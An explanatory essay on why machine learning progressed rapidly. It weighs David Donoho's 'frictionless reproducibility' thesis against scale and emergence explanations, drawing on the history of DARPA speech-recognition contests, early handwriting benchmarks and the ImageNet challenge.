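# Shared data, shared code and public benchmarks as an explanation of rapid progress in machine learning

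## The claim and the two explanations it competes with

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which a program gets its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. It has progressed very fast since about 2010. In 2010 a human could still win a public match against the best publicly available Go program running on a single computer, but in 2016 a program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Programs that label photographs, translate between languages and predict the shapes of proteins made similar gains over the same period, which few people in the field had expected.

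People disagree about why machine learning has progressed so fast. The usual explanation is bigger computers and more data. Another is that new abilities seem to appear without warning in large models. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the Stanford statistician David Donoho attributed this speed to researchers publishing their data, publishing code that a stranger can run within minutes, and competing on public tests with an agreed score. In his view, outsiders see the stream of results this produces and mistake it for a mysterious new power inside the machines.

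If Donoho is right that shared data, shared code and public benchmarks explain the rapid progress in machine learning, other sciences could speed up by adopting them, and a laboratory that stops publishing should sooner or later lose its lead. Neither conclusion follows if growth in computing is the main cause.

### How the field keeps score

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, a researcher runs examples through it, measures how far the output is from the right answer (the loss), changes the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The loss is high when a model that labels pictures gives wrong or unsure labels, or when a language model badly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word).

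A model with enough parameters can memorise its training examples, so doing well on them proves very little. Researchers therefore set some examples aside before training and use them only for scoring. This held-out test set is the foundation of empirical machine learning, which judges a method by its score on data it has not trained on, without requiring a proof that the method ought to work. A benchmark is a fixed task, dataset and scoring method that everybody can use. A leaderboard is the public ranking of entries by their benchmark score.

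CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs, trucks and ships, is a typical case. A model that labels 9,300 out of 10,000 test pictures correctly scores 93 per cent, and anyone who claims a better method has to beat that number on the same pictures. In his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt cites a count of more than 15,000 papers that report CIFAR-10 scores.

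The use of public benchmarks never had much theory behind it. Statisticians advise researchers to lock the test set away, since someone who tries enough variants against it will eventually find one that scores well by luck. Machine-learning researchers published their test sets online anyway, and Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". The damage was smaller than one might fear. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) examined more than a hundred contests on the platform Kaggle. During each contest, entrants could tune their methods against a public ranking, but the final ranking came from a separate test set that the organisers used only once. The two rankings mostly agreed, which would be unlikely if the entrants had merely been fitting luck.

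Hardt adds that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another far better than accuracy scores, which change even between similar datasets. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that resembles the famous ImageNet image collection only in size, and trained the leading models of the ImageNet years on it from scratch. The models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. A leaderboard is therefore decent evidence that one method beats another, but rather poor evidence of how well either would do elsewhere. For language models, even rankings are less reliable, because the models train on large parts of the web, which may include the test questions or something close to them.

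The debate also involves compute, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run a model, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). A model with more parameters needs more arithmetic for each example, and more data means more examples, so compute rises with both.

### Donoho's argument

Researchers have always wanted to work on their predecessors' data, rerun their predecessors' programs and score new methods the same way as old ones, but until recently they mostly could not. Donoho names three practices that make this possible. Data sharing makes datasets available to anyone. Code sharing, in his strict sense, lets a different researcher re-execute the complete workflow exactly. A challenge is a contest with a public dataset, a prescribed numerical measure of performance, enrolled competitors and a public leaderboard.

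All of these go back decades, but Donoho argues that they became open online services in the 2010s. A researcher can download a dataset from a public repository, open somebody else's analysis in a Jupyter notebook (a document that mixes text with runnable code) and enter the result in a contest on a platform such as CodaLab. In the best implementations, each step takes one line of code and requires no permission. Donoho calls this frictionless reproducibility, meaning that anyone can rerun a published computation, or a modified version of it, with almost no effort.

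Donoho contrasts it with what he calls in-principle reproducibility, which careful authors used to offer. They published a description with some of the code and some of the data, and a determined reader could roughly rebuild the result or get stuck on an undocumented step. Experienced researchers learned to distrust one another's findings. Open-source software helped, but a computational experiment also depends on exact software versions and machine settings. Researchers could share these completely only after cloud computing made it normal to package a whole environment for reuse. Other fields still have a lot of friction. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025), which urges psychologists to take Donoho's advice, cites a large replication analysis in which 38 per cent of the shared code was unusable and only 31 per cent of workflows could be reproduced.

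Donoho insists that a field needs all three practices at once. He sets out what goes wrong when one is absent:

| Practices in place | Missing practice | What the gap blocks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sharing, code sharing | Contests | There is no defined task | Exploratory data analysis |
| Data sharing, contests | Code sharing | Nobody can build on the code of others | The Netflix contest; biometric contests run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency |
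| Code sharing, contests | Data sharing | There is no common dataset | Clinical research on human subjects |

The need for a contest is the least obvious part of the claim, and he says he came to accept it against his own inclinations. He argues that a contest reduces a contribution to one number, which gives many strangers the same thing to care about and something definite to reproduce. However, if the code is not shared, competitors learn who won but not how, and the winner may have succeeded through arbitrary tweaks and random noise.

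In Donoho's account, when all the practices are in place, an unplanned institution forms, which he calls the frictionless research exchange. Researchers share code, data and results and use what others have shared, and everyone can see what works from leaderboards and public referee reports. He says this exchange produces critical review by the whole community, much as trading on a financial exchange produces prices. Each researcher privately tweaks a method, scores it and tweaks it again in quick succession. When one of them posts a better score along with the code, competitors start their own tweaking from there. Progress speeds up because more people can contribute and they lose less energy wondering whether reported results are real.

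The exchange also needs a community with the right habits, and he says explicitly that a solitary researcher who shares everything will not set off rapid progress. This condition is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If a field shares everything and still progresses slowly, a defender can always reply that it lacked such a community.

The essay's title comes from a bolder claim. Ray Kurzweil, the technologist who popularized the phrase "the singularity", drew a chart in which the time between notable events in history shrinks towards zero. Donoho borrows this criterion without Kurzweil's prophecy. He says that in computational research, the human effort needed to reproduce one result is shrinking towards zero, and that this makes the time a whole field takes to adopt a new dominant method fall essentially to zero as well. He compares this to superconductivity, where electrical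 resistance vanishes.

Donoho's example comes from biology. Single-cell RNA sequencing records which genes are active in individual cells, and it produces tables so large that biologists need software to interpret them. A paper in a leading journal used a new software package, Seurat, and its data and code were organized so clearly that readers could easily reproduce the results and run the same analysis on their own data. Donoho was working with a computational biologist at the time, and in an early meeting they asked what Seurat was and whether to trust it. A few meetings later, the biologist came back from a conference and said that Seurat was everywhere and that nobody would take them seriously if they presented their data any other way. Donoho studied several competing packages and concluded that Seurat had spread because it took the least effort to adopt.

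The story supports less than Donoho needs. It shows that a method spread fast, but not that it was better than its rivals, and Donoho himself attributes the spread to ease of use and attractive plots, "almost divorced from other considerations". The story also involves no contest, and according to his own table, a field with shared data and shared code but no leaderboard should have been stuck. The same problem arises with another of his examples, the speed with which virologists had vaccine candidates after the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus went online in January 2020. He credits shared data and shared code, and there was no leaderboard. Perhaps a method can spread simply because it takes little effort to adopt, and a field needs the contest for something else, such as raising a score.

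If shared data, shared code and public benchmarks explain the rapid progress, the particular method matters less. Donoho therefore holds that without deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers), some other technique would have played its role after 2012.

The evidence is mostly Donoho's testimony. He draws on almost fifty years of experience with data-driven computing, and a dataset he gathered by hand was used in a data-analysis challenge as early as 1983. He gives examples from many fields and marks several of his central claims as opinion. Fields with fewer of the three practices seem slower to him, but he does not measure how fast errors fell in fields with all three compared with fields that had two, or before and after a field adopted the missing one. The nearest thing to a statistic is a citation ranking from September 2023, which placed three computer-science conferences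 (CVPR, NeurIPS and ICLR) among the top ten venues in all of science. Ten years earlier, none of them was in the top ten. The ranking measures attention, which one would expect to increase whatever had caused the progress.

### The discussion in the journal and after it

The *Harvard Data Science Review* published the essay in January 2024, along with sixteen discussions. In the titles of their discussions, Juliana Freire asked whether the pattern can scale beyond machine learning, and Peter Rousseeuw asked whether there might be an alternate history for the field. Other fields soon took up the essay. *Human Brain Mapping at the Singularity*, for example, considers what it means for neuroscience.

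Benjamin Recht, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, contributed *The Mechanics of Frictionless Reproducibility* and has continued to defend the causal claim in full. In *Metascience of Pull Requests*, Recht (2025) calls the culture of frictionless reproducibility "the primary driver" of progress in machine learning. He explains why it works by analogy with distributed optimisation, a technique in which many computers work on one mathematical problem at the same time and pool their partial improvements. He also endorses the description of machine-learning papers as advertisements for pull requests, which are programmers' proposals to merge changes into shared code. In both images, each paper offers a small change to a common stock, and a reader who doubts it can run the code instead of reading ninety pages of robustness checks.

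Recht is arguing mainly against statisticians who want more significance tests and error bars in machine learning. Like Donoho, he relies on his reading of the field's history as evidence. He complains that people in the field would rather invent more tests than find out why the practice works so well, so he in effect admits that the mechanism is still unexplained. His standard of openness is strict enough to exclude open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because outsiders who do not know the training data can learn only so much from adjusting the model.

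Andrew Gelman (2024), in *Hopes and Limitations of Reproducible Statistics and Machine Learning*, is sympathetic to Donoho's essay but makes an important qualification. He lists the usual causes of progress as new algorithms, big data and fast parallel computing, and credits Donoho with adding the social setting. He agrees that shared code and public data have helped algorithms develop, but says they have also spread "ideas that would have been developed anyway". To the extent that sharing does this, it explains how quickly methods spread much better than it explains how quickly new ones appear.

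Gelman also doesn't assume that reproducible work is good work, since researchers can be open and honest and still produce results that fail to replicate. He also relays a complaint from computer scientists that much prominent conference research still can't be reproduced. By their account, a professor supervises many students who each need several papers a year, and every paper has to claim a breakthrough. A convenient way to get one is to tune the method to the problem and leave out the details.

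*Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) cites a figure of one third for researchers who share their data. It says that fewer share source code, and that the code they share is often incomplete or only a sketch of a program. Donoho sometimes writes "near-frictionless", so he knows that the ideal was never fully met. His account could still hold if the few papers that everyone builds on are the ones that come with working code, but that claim needs its own evidence.

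An older objection is that open code can get in the way. *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* (2022) distinguishes replication, in which a second team reruns the original code on the original data, from reproduction, in which the team gets the same result without them. Releasing code may make replication easier but still create new problems for reproduction. The paper's examples are word2vec, a method for turning words into lists of numbers, and Adam, a very widely used training procedure. It argues that in both cases having the code did not help researchers understand the method, or even delayed their understanding. This does not refute Donoho's claim about speed. If anything, it fits the Seurat case, in which a field widely adopted a tool before its users had much reason to trust it.

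Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), including Donoho himself, argue in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that rapid advances have led to an explosion of publications, including misleading and flawed ones. The frictionless exchange was meant to produce critical review as a by-product, but their call for a separate track suggests that it does not always do so.

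Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist whose comments Gelman printed on his blog in *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity*, agrees that frictionless reproducibility was a critical driver. She says another was that researchers can build almost any measure of success into the loss, and so train directly for the measure others will judge them by. That would raise scores fast whether or not the field was open. It also adds to her doubt about how much of the recorded progress is overfit to the standard benchmarks. In 2023 she described a graph of "certified robustness", the degree to which a model's output is guaranteed not to change when its input changes slightly. By her account, it had hardly improved in seven or eight years.

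Data sharing and fair contests have also begun to conflict. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) recommends that researchers treat test data as leaked once anyone shares it online or sends it over a network to a model. Donoho's scheme puts a public dataset at the centre of every contest, but publishing the test data may make it unreliable for evaluating models that train on the web.

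Donoho answered the discussants in July 2024, in his *Rejoinder to Discussion of "Data Science at the Singularity"*. A reader who commented on Gelman's blog post reports that the reply emphasises the social and community side of data science. The reader was unpersuaded and thought it naive to believe that openness must win because it is so productive. Laws protect medical and educational records, the reader argues, and firms keep code secret whenever secrecy is more profitable than sharing. The reader adds that even on Kaggle, many contests now hide what the variables mean, so entrants work on columns labelled only Var1 to Var400.

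### Scale and emergence

According to the scale explanation, machine learning improved mainly because researchers trained larger models on more data with more compute. Its main support is the scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, data and compute. Hardt says that training loss falls predictably as all three grow together. The formula is typically a power law, under which loss keeps falling but each further cut takes far more compute. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, an illustrative value, then ten times the compute cuts loss by about 11 per cent, and cutting it by another 11 per cent takes ten times as much compute again. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the view its best-known statement in a 2019 blog post, *The Bitter Lesson*, where he argued that general methods that can use more compute beat methods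 into which researchers have built their own ideas. Donoho calls this "brutal scaling" and grants that it worked for a decade, but doubts that anyone can afford another.

The emergence explanation is about abilities, whereas scaling laws are about loss. An emergent ability is one that smaller models lack and larger models have. As models grow, their loss may fall smoothly while their score on a task such as multi-step arithmetic stays at the level of guessing, then climbs steeply at some size. If many abilities arrive like this, progress is rapid because larger models keep crossing thresholds, and nobody can predict from smaller models what the next one will do. Hardt recalls that for a while there seemed to be nothing left to do except watch new abilities emerge. The explanation treats scale as the driver of progress but adds that abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably, which can be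 false even if scale is what matters most.

The overall record of the 2010s can't separate these explanations, because the proposed causes all grew together. Donoho estimates that the world's computing capacity is perhaps 10,000 times what it was at the start of the smartphone era, with a further factor of 1,000 from better ways of organising the work. He thinks this growth made the sharing services possible, while someone who credits scale would call it the cause of the progress. Sharing also makes compute more productive, because a laboratory with a large budget can spend it on the best published method instead of rediscovering one. The tweaking that Donoho admires also uses compute, since each tweak requires another training run.

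### Three meanings of "emergent" and three things to explain

The word "emergent" has caused a good deal of confusion here. In the technical sense, it describes scores that are near chance in small models and well above chance in large ones. In the popular sense, which Donoho attacks, it describes a superpower that has somehow arisen inside the big laboratories and may soon threaten everybody. Donoho himself uses "emergent superpower" to mean the collective behaviour of researchers who can reuse one another's work without effort, which a community acquires even though no single researcher has it.

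His argument against the popular sense does not affect the technical one. Even if no laboratory has a mysterious power, abilities might still jump with model size, and a plot of scores against size would show this. And if the jumps turned out to be an artefact of how researchers score the tests, that would not be evidence that a research community has superpowers.

"Rapid progress" is just as ambiguous, because it covers several facts that may have different causes. One is how fast methods spread, and Seurat is evidence only about that. Another is how much performance on a fixed task improves over the years. Evidence for that has to include scores, dates and some account of what changed between them, and a method's popularity is no substitute. Scores also have limits. In another post, Recht maintains that no leaderboard will settle what generative AI is worth, and that people will decide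 it by what they pay for.

The remaining fact to explain is that jumps surprise people. Donoho argues that outsiders miss the steady small improvements and notice only the final product. The public discovered ChatGPT in late 2022 and credited one company, while he sees it as the result of a decade of work by the whole field of language processing. This may well be true of the public, but it is less convincing for specialists, who had followed the improvements all along. If they were surprised too, then either the ability arrived abruptly or their measurements had failed to show it developing.

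Donoho moves from the spread of methods to the rise of performance with little argument, and most of the objections above apply to that step. His explanation can be tested against cases where sharing, compute and sudden jumps do not occur together. Closed laboratories are the obvious cases, but a laboratory that keeps its own work secret can still read everyone else's. On the open-research explanation, it might therefore do very well for a time, and the full harm of secrecy would show only once many laboratories had stopped sharing their work. Donoho expects any lead won by secrecy and spending to be temporary.

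The table treats each explanation as if it were the main cause of progress. The entry on who leads under open research is Donoho's forecast, and the other entries follow from the definitions.

| Explanation | If sharing stops | If compute stops growing | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open research | Progress slows across the field, after a delay in which closed laboratories live off earlier public work | Progress continues, because researchers go on improving one another's methods | The open community; it soon catches up with any closed laboratory that gets ahead |
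| Scale | Progress continues wherever budgets keep growing | Progress slows sharply, and better methods bring only small gains | Whoever can pay for the most compute, whether or not they publish |
| Emergence | Jumps continue in the largest models, whoever trains them | New abilities stop appearing, though existing ones may still improve | Whoever first trains a model above the size at which an ability appears; the lead opens abruptly |

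## Speech recognition before and after shared tests

Speech recognition allows a rough before-and-after test of Donoho's claim. The main American sponsor in both periods was the Pentagon's research agency (first called ARPA, later DARPA), and its goal was much the same, a machine that could handle ordinary speech. In the 1970s, each research team tested its system on its own task. From 1987, the teams' systems transcribed the same unseen recordings, and a government institute counted the mistakes.

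### Before the common tests

In 1969, John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who had supervised the invention of the transistor, attacked speech research in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. He objected to the field's methods because researchers spent a lot of time and money building systems without learning anything definite. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment". Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, quotes the line in slides for the Linguistic Data Consortium, *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (2018).

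Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, say that Pierce largely ended interest in funding computational work on language until 1986, apart from one last attempt at speech. That attempt, ARPA's speech-understanding programme, ran from 1971 to 1976. ARPA set every team the same broad target, including a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, but let each choose its own subject matter and grammar. In the final tests, Harpy, from Carnegie Mellon University, understood 95 per cent of its sentences, and HWIM, from the company BBN, understood 44 per cent. But Harpy's grammar allowed about 33 possible words at a typical point in a sentence, while HWIM's allowed about 196. The subject matter also differed, as Harpy answered questions about documents and HWIM answered questions about travel budgets. Because of these differences, nobody could say how much of the gap came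 from the recogniser and how much from the task.

Without comparable results, funders relied on impressions. Koch and Peterson cite a DARPA-commissioned history of the agency's 1980s computing programme. According to the history, programme managers who lacked the expertise to assess the work judged it by "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" when grant-holders gave talks.

Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, write that each research proposal in those years promised more than the last, and that when a grant ended, the researchers declared the old problems solved and asked for money to attack something harder. Before Kenneth Church wrote an early paper on labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, people told him that this and every other problem in syntax had been solved. He was frightened to present such a modest topic in 1988, but the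 audience liked seeing a solution that actually worked.

### A contest to reassure the funders

By the mid-1980s, DARPA was willing to pay for speech research again if it could measure the results. Koch and Peterson credit the programme manager Allen Sears with proposing, in 1985, a competition on recordings that the entrants had not seen. Orr and Kang's *AI as a Sport* (2024) and Church's *Emerging trends* (2017) instead credit Charles Wayne, the programme manager who organised the first contest in 1987. Church adds that no other sort of programme could have got funding in America at the time. In a 2011 abstract for a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Liberman says that the tests began as an attempt to guard against fraud. DARPA wanted to avoid another embarrassment, and faster progress was secondary.

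Two systems entered in 1987. Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon used handwritten rules. BBN used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of hidden states that roughly correspond to pieces of sounds. The model assigns probabilities to moving from one state to the next and to each state producing a given bit of audio. The system estimates these probabilities from recorded examples, then searches for the words most likely to have produced a new recording.

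BBN's system won narrowly, which surprised everyone involved. Five more teams took part the following year, and the hidden Markov model beat the rule-based system decisively, settling a dispute that had gone on for years. John Makhoul, who helped build the model at BBN, told Koch and Peterson that linguists who preferred theory had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering".

### One round of testing

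The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, ran the tests. Researchers prepared with transcribed recordings from earlier rounds and other collections. The Linguistic Data Consortium, a data archive at the University of Pennsylvania, still distributes many of these, according to its page *NIST Evaluations*.

*The 1997 Hub-5NE Evaluation Plan* gives the timetable for a round of speech recognition tests on conversations in Arabic, German, Mandarin and Spanish. NIST sent out the test recordings on 29 August and withheld the correct transcripts. The teams ran their recognisers on their own computers and had to return the output by 19 September. NIST scored it, and the participants met from 4 to 6 November to discuss the findings. Any group that found the task worthwhile could enter. Under the rules that Liberman describes, participants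 had to reveal their methods to the sponsor and to one another when the results came out. Teams could then use the old test material to prepare for later rounds.

In Sears's original design, the winner got the grant. Orr and Kang report that some laboratories joined without DARPA funding, so the money was not the only attraction. One researcher they mention compared the new regime to being back in first grade, with somebody telling you exactly what to do and then testing you over and over.

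NIST reported the word error rate. A scoring program lines up the recogniser's output with the correct transcript (the reference) and counts the words the recogniser has substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). If the reference has N words, then:

Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose someone says the ten words "list the ships that left the harbour on Monday morning", and the recogniser returns "list the chips that left harbour on a Monday morning". It has substituted "chips" for "ships", deleted one "the" and inserted an "a". Its word error rate is (1 + 1 + 1) / 10, or 30 per cent. The rate can exceed 100 per cent because a recogniser can insert any number of extra words.

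The measure counts all mistakes equally, although "chips" ruins the sentence and the extra "a" hardly matters. Deshmukh and Ganapathiraju, reporting on a DARPA workshop in 1998, say that participants mainly wanted to find a better one, since the field was moving from transcription towards understanding speech and searching it for information.

### How far the errors fell

DARPA's managers made the task harder whenever error rates fell, so a single curve for the whole period would mean very little. The chart in *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark* starts in 1988 with Resource Management, in which people read aloud sentences that used a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Later tasks included newspaper text read aloud, spontaneous requests for flight information, news broadcasts and Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers.

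By 1990, Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx system had an error rate of about 6 per cent on Resource Management, using a grammar that limited the possible next words. On English news broadcasts, the lowest error rate was about 27 per cent in 1996 and about 14 per cent in 1998, though the test recordings were new each year. Switchboard allows a longer comparison, because researchers kept using the calls from NIST's 2000 test. Cambridge University's system had an error rate of 19.3 per cent on them that year. Microsoft reported 5.9 per cent in 2016, the same rate it measured for professional transcribers, and 5.1 per cent in 2017.

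Church and Hestness accept that error rates on Switchboard are within the range of disagreement between people, but they don't conclude that machines are as good as people, because human transcribers who disagree usually have a difference of opinion, while a computer makes mistakes that no person would ever make. They also describe a large gap between scores in academic contests and performance on the tasks sponsors care about, which they name after Jack Godfrey, who observed it. According to slides from the speech-research group ISIP, performance in the field is typically two to four times worse than in an evaluation. The fall in error on the fixed Switchboard test is real, but the 5 per cent figure shouldn't be used to predict the error rate in a noisy room.

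### What the comparison can't separate

Other things besides shared tests changed between the 1970s and the 1990s. Hidden Markov models, the method that won the contest, date from the 1960s, before the contest began. Makhoul attributes their late success to computers having been too slow, and digital recordings too scarce, to train models with so many parameters. IBM had also worked on statistical speech recognition since the early 1970s without relying on DARPA's tests. These models would probably have succeeded eventually even without shared tests.

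The 1987 contest held computing roughly constant, since both teams had the machines of that year and were tested on the same recordings. General growth in computing therefore can't explain why one beat the other, though it may well explain why BBN could win in 1987 and not ten years earlier. The test produced a result that the losing side could not easily explain away. Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx, which Kai-Fu Lee developed in Reddy's group, also used hidden Markov models.

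The later gains are harder to interpret. Between 1996 and 1998, the error rate on news broadcasts halved while the training recordings available to the contestants grew severalfold. The extra data fits the scale explanation, but the contestants had it because the programme collected and shared it, which fits the open research explanation. The fall in error is therefore not evidence for one over the other.

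A better comparison would be a task with the same computers and statistical methods but worse tests. Church and Hestness describe something close to this: part-of-speech tagging, a labelling task that Church worked on in the 1980s. Human judges agree with one another about as often as the systems agree with the judges, so researchers can no longer tell from the score whether a system is better or the judges just disagree. Church and Hestness say this has held back progress for decades. The open-research explanation predicts that, but they are relying on their own judgement as participants, and there may have been little left to gain.

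### What spread without shared code

The programme fell short of Donoho's standard for code sharing. Contestants had to explain their methods but didn't have to give rivals a program to rerun, and companies such as BBN competed with systems they had built in-house. Public toolkits became important only gradually. Sphinx and HTK, a toolkit from Cambridge, became free to download in 2000. According to Donoho's table of missing practices, researchers in a field with data and contests but no shared code can't build on each other's code. This was mostly true of speech researchers in the 1990s, but they still made progress.

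Teams also learned from one another at workshops, where those that had just lost by a known margin heard the winners explain what they had done. A competent group could write its own hidden Markov model from a description and test it on the shared recordings. If the new program got a similar error rate, the group had probably understood the method. The test therefore did part of the job that Donoho assigns to shared code, though rebuilding a system takes months rather than the minutes needed to download one.

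Orr and Kang say that researchers also began to score their own systems every hour on data they had set aside, and made small, steady progress. According to Church and Hestness, evaluation sections were unusual in computational linguistics papers in the early 1990s but standard a decade later. Liberman suggests in his abstract that the most important effects may have been lower barriers to entry and faster communication between researchers. This is close to Donoho's account of why sharing works, and it suggests that shared code speeds up the exchange but isn't required for it.

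Conversational speech recognition does not fit Donoho's claim, made in a footnote, that challenge problems repeatedly drove performance from poor to human level on voice and other kinds of data before deep learning. Cambridge's error rate in 2000 was 19.3 per cent, more than three times the rate Microsoft later measured for professional transcribers. Microsoft used neural networks to match those transcribers.

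### An earlier test on handwriting

Researchers had tried a shared test before DARPA did. Around 1960, several American laboratories were working on programs to read handwritten characters, and each tested its method on its own samples. Orr and Kang describe how Bill Highleyman and his colleague Kamentsky, at Bell Labs, asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, then scanned the resulting 1,800 characters onto punched cards and used them to compare methods. One method, by Bledsoe and Browning, had scored 78.4 per cent in its inventors' own tests but only 19.6 per cent on the new data.

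The drop shows how little a score meant when every laboratory had its own data, though it doesn't prove that the method was bad, since Highleyman's characters may have been harder to read. Bledsoe defended his method by training it on the characters of 40 writers and testing it on those of the remaining ten. Orr and Kang think this was probably the first documented split between training and test data.

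Highleyman offered to mail the data to anyone who paid for copying and shipping. He warned that it was an incomplete and temporary standard, and that a proper one would need more thought, but other researchers used it anyway. Orr and Kang see this as the first step in a history where a community forms around shared data, DARPA standardises the testing, and the Netflix Prize of the 2000s turns it into a public competition.

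Church and Hestness say that researchers in information retrieval, the study of how to search collections of documents, had promoted shared tests since the 1960s. They add that reviewers in that field gave good marks to papers with good numbers, whichever school they came from. The idea was therefore available some twenty years before DARPA applied it to speech, so the tests alone are unlikely to explain the timing of the progress. It is more plausible that they needed faster computers and more digital data to have much effect.

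### Agreement and its price

Koch and Peterson put the DARPA contests at the centre of their history of AI research. They interviewed 45 people, including officials at DARPA and NIST who introduced the tests, and tracked five families of methods through 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018. In their account, AI researchers in the early decades belonged to rival schools that could not agree on what made a theory good. Some wanted to imitate the brain, some wanted to imitate the mind, and some wanted to build on formal logic. Benchmarks allowed the field to progress without settling this, because a higher score was enough to recommend a method, and everyone could see from a large jump in scores which idea to look at next.

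Koch and Peterson think as highly of the effect as Donoho does, but they describe a very different institution. Donoho's research exchange arises spontaneously once sharing is easy, whereas the one in speech recognition came from a funder that chose the problems, divided them into tasks and defined success. Koch and Peterson argue that AI researchers made their most dramatic progress largely because they had given up control over these choices. If this is right, a field that copies the three practices without a determined sponsor may benefit less than Donoho expects.

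They also blame benchmarking for a "monoculture", a field with a single dominant approach. When publication depends on beating the best score, the safest project is a small change to the method that holds it. By their counts, the number of papers on neural networks rose very rapidly from 2013 while the number on other methods stayed level, so the other methods' share of a fast-growing field shrank. In a newer version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, they describe the relationship between benchmarks and large neural networks as a symbiosis. Benchmarks reward accuracy, at which these networks excel, and the networks are so opaque that reviewers find it harder to judge them by anything else.

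The dates suggest that benchmarks alone could not have narrowed the field, and Koch and Peterson do not say that they did. For about 25 years after the first DARPA contest, researchers worked on decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks. Each was popular at some point, and all were reasonably competitive. The field narrowed when neural networks turned out to make far better use of graphics chips and very large datasets, and when companies with plenty of both began to set its agenda.

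Paper counts also can't show whether the narrowing was a mistake. Scientists who find a better method ought to adopt it, and presumably would under any sensible system of evaluation. Church, who had helped bring statistical methods into computational linguistics and had only wanted "a seat at the table", later regretted that his side had left so little room for anyone else. But to show that the field lost accuracy, one would need a neglected method that could have done as well. Donoho believes there was one, and says that a more explainable and much cheaper design could have matched the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest.

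## ImageNet and the turn to neural networks in 2012

Donoho is referring to the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a contest begun in 2010 in which programs had to name the objects in photographs. In 2012 a neural network now known as AlexNet won by a wide margin, and two years later almost every team used the same kind of network. People who credit shared benchmarks and those who credit computing power both cite this result.

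### The data and the contest

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs, sorted under nouns from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings. According to the organisers' own account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), they collected pictures from Flickr and other search engines and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to check them. For the ImageNet contest, they chose 1,000 classes with about 1.2 million training images. PASCAL VOC, a similar yearly contest that began in 2005, had only 20 classes and, in 2010, fewer than 20,000 images.

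Entrants trained their programs on the labelled images and ran them on test images whose labels the organisers held back. They sent their answers, but not their programs, to a server. They learned the results when the competition closed and could explain their methods at a workshop afterwards.

Each photograph has only one official label, although it may show several things. A program could therefore make five guesses per image, and the organisers counted the image as correct if any of the five matched:

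Top-5 error = images on which all five guesses are wrong / all test images

The ImageNet competition counted a program as correct if any of its five guesses matched the image's label. For a picture of a spaniel on a sofa labelled "Welsh springer spaniel", a program could guess "sofa" first and the right breed fourth and still be correct. Five random guesses would all be wrong 99.5 per cent of the time, and one team had that same error rate in 2014.

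The table gives the two best teams each year, counting only entries that used the official training data.

| Year | Winner | Winner's top-5 error | Runner-up's top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | 33.6% |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| 2012 | AlexNet (University of Toronto) | 16.4% | 26.2% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% | 7.3% |

In 2015 a network called ResNet won the ImageNet competition with an error rate of 3.57 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for a trained person, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

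The winning ImageNet entries of 2010 and 2011 used features that people had designed. They measured properties of small patches, such as the direction of edges, combined the measurements into one long list of numbers for each image, and trained a fairly simple classifier on the lists. AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky built with Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, had 60 million parameters and learned its own features from the raw colour values of the pixels.

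AlexNet's lead of nearly ten percentage points was far too large to be due to chance. Russakovsky and colleagues resampled the test images thousands of times to see how much each score might vary, and AlexNet's error stayed between 16.0 and 16.8 per cent in 99.9 per cent of the samples.

The runner-up, the best of the older methods, had an error rate of 26.2 per cent, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. The organisers had changed some of the classes, so the difference means little, but there is no sign that the older methods were still improving. Without AlexNet, the 2012 results would have shown no progress, even though the data was public and the contest was in its third year. One such year is weak evidence against the open-research explanation, but it suggests that a leaderboard can't help much when nobody enters a better idea.

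### What AlexNet owed to data, contest, hardware and old ideas

Shared data helps to explain why a network like AlexNet could win in 2012 and not in 2005, though not why it beat the runner-up, since all the entrants had the same training images. A model with 60 million parameters easily memorises a small dataset. Researchers who used Caltech 101, an early standard collection, commonly trained on 15 to 30 images per class, while ImageNet offered over a thousand. More data still helped at that size. The Toronto team also submitted an entry trained on additional ImageNet pictures, and its error was lower, at 15.3 per cent.

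The ImageNet contest made the result hard to dispute, much as DARPA's 1987 test had done for hidden Markov models, but it contributed no technique. If the Toronto team had reported a ten-point gain on pictures it chose itself, the result would have been much easier to ignore.

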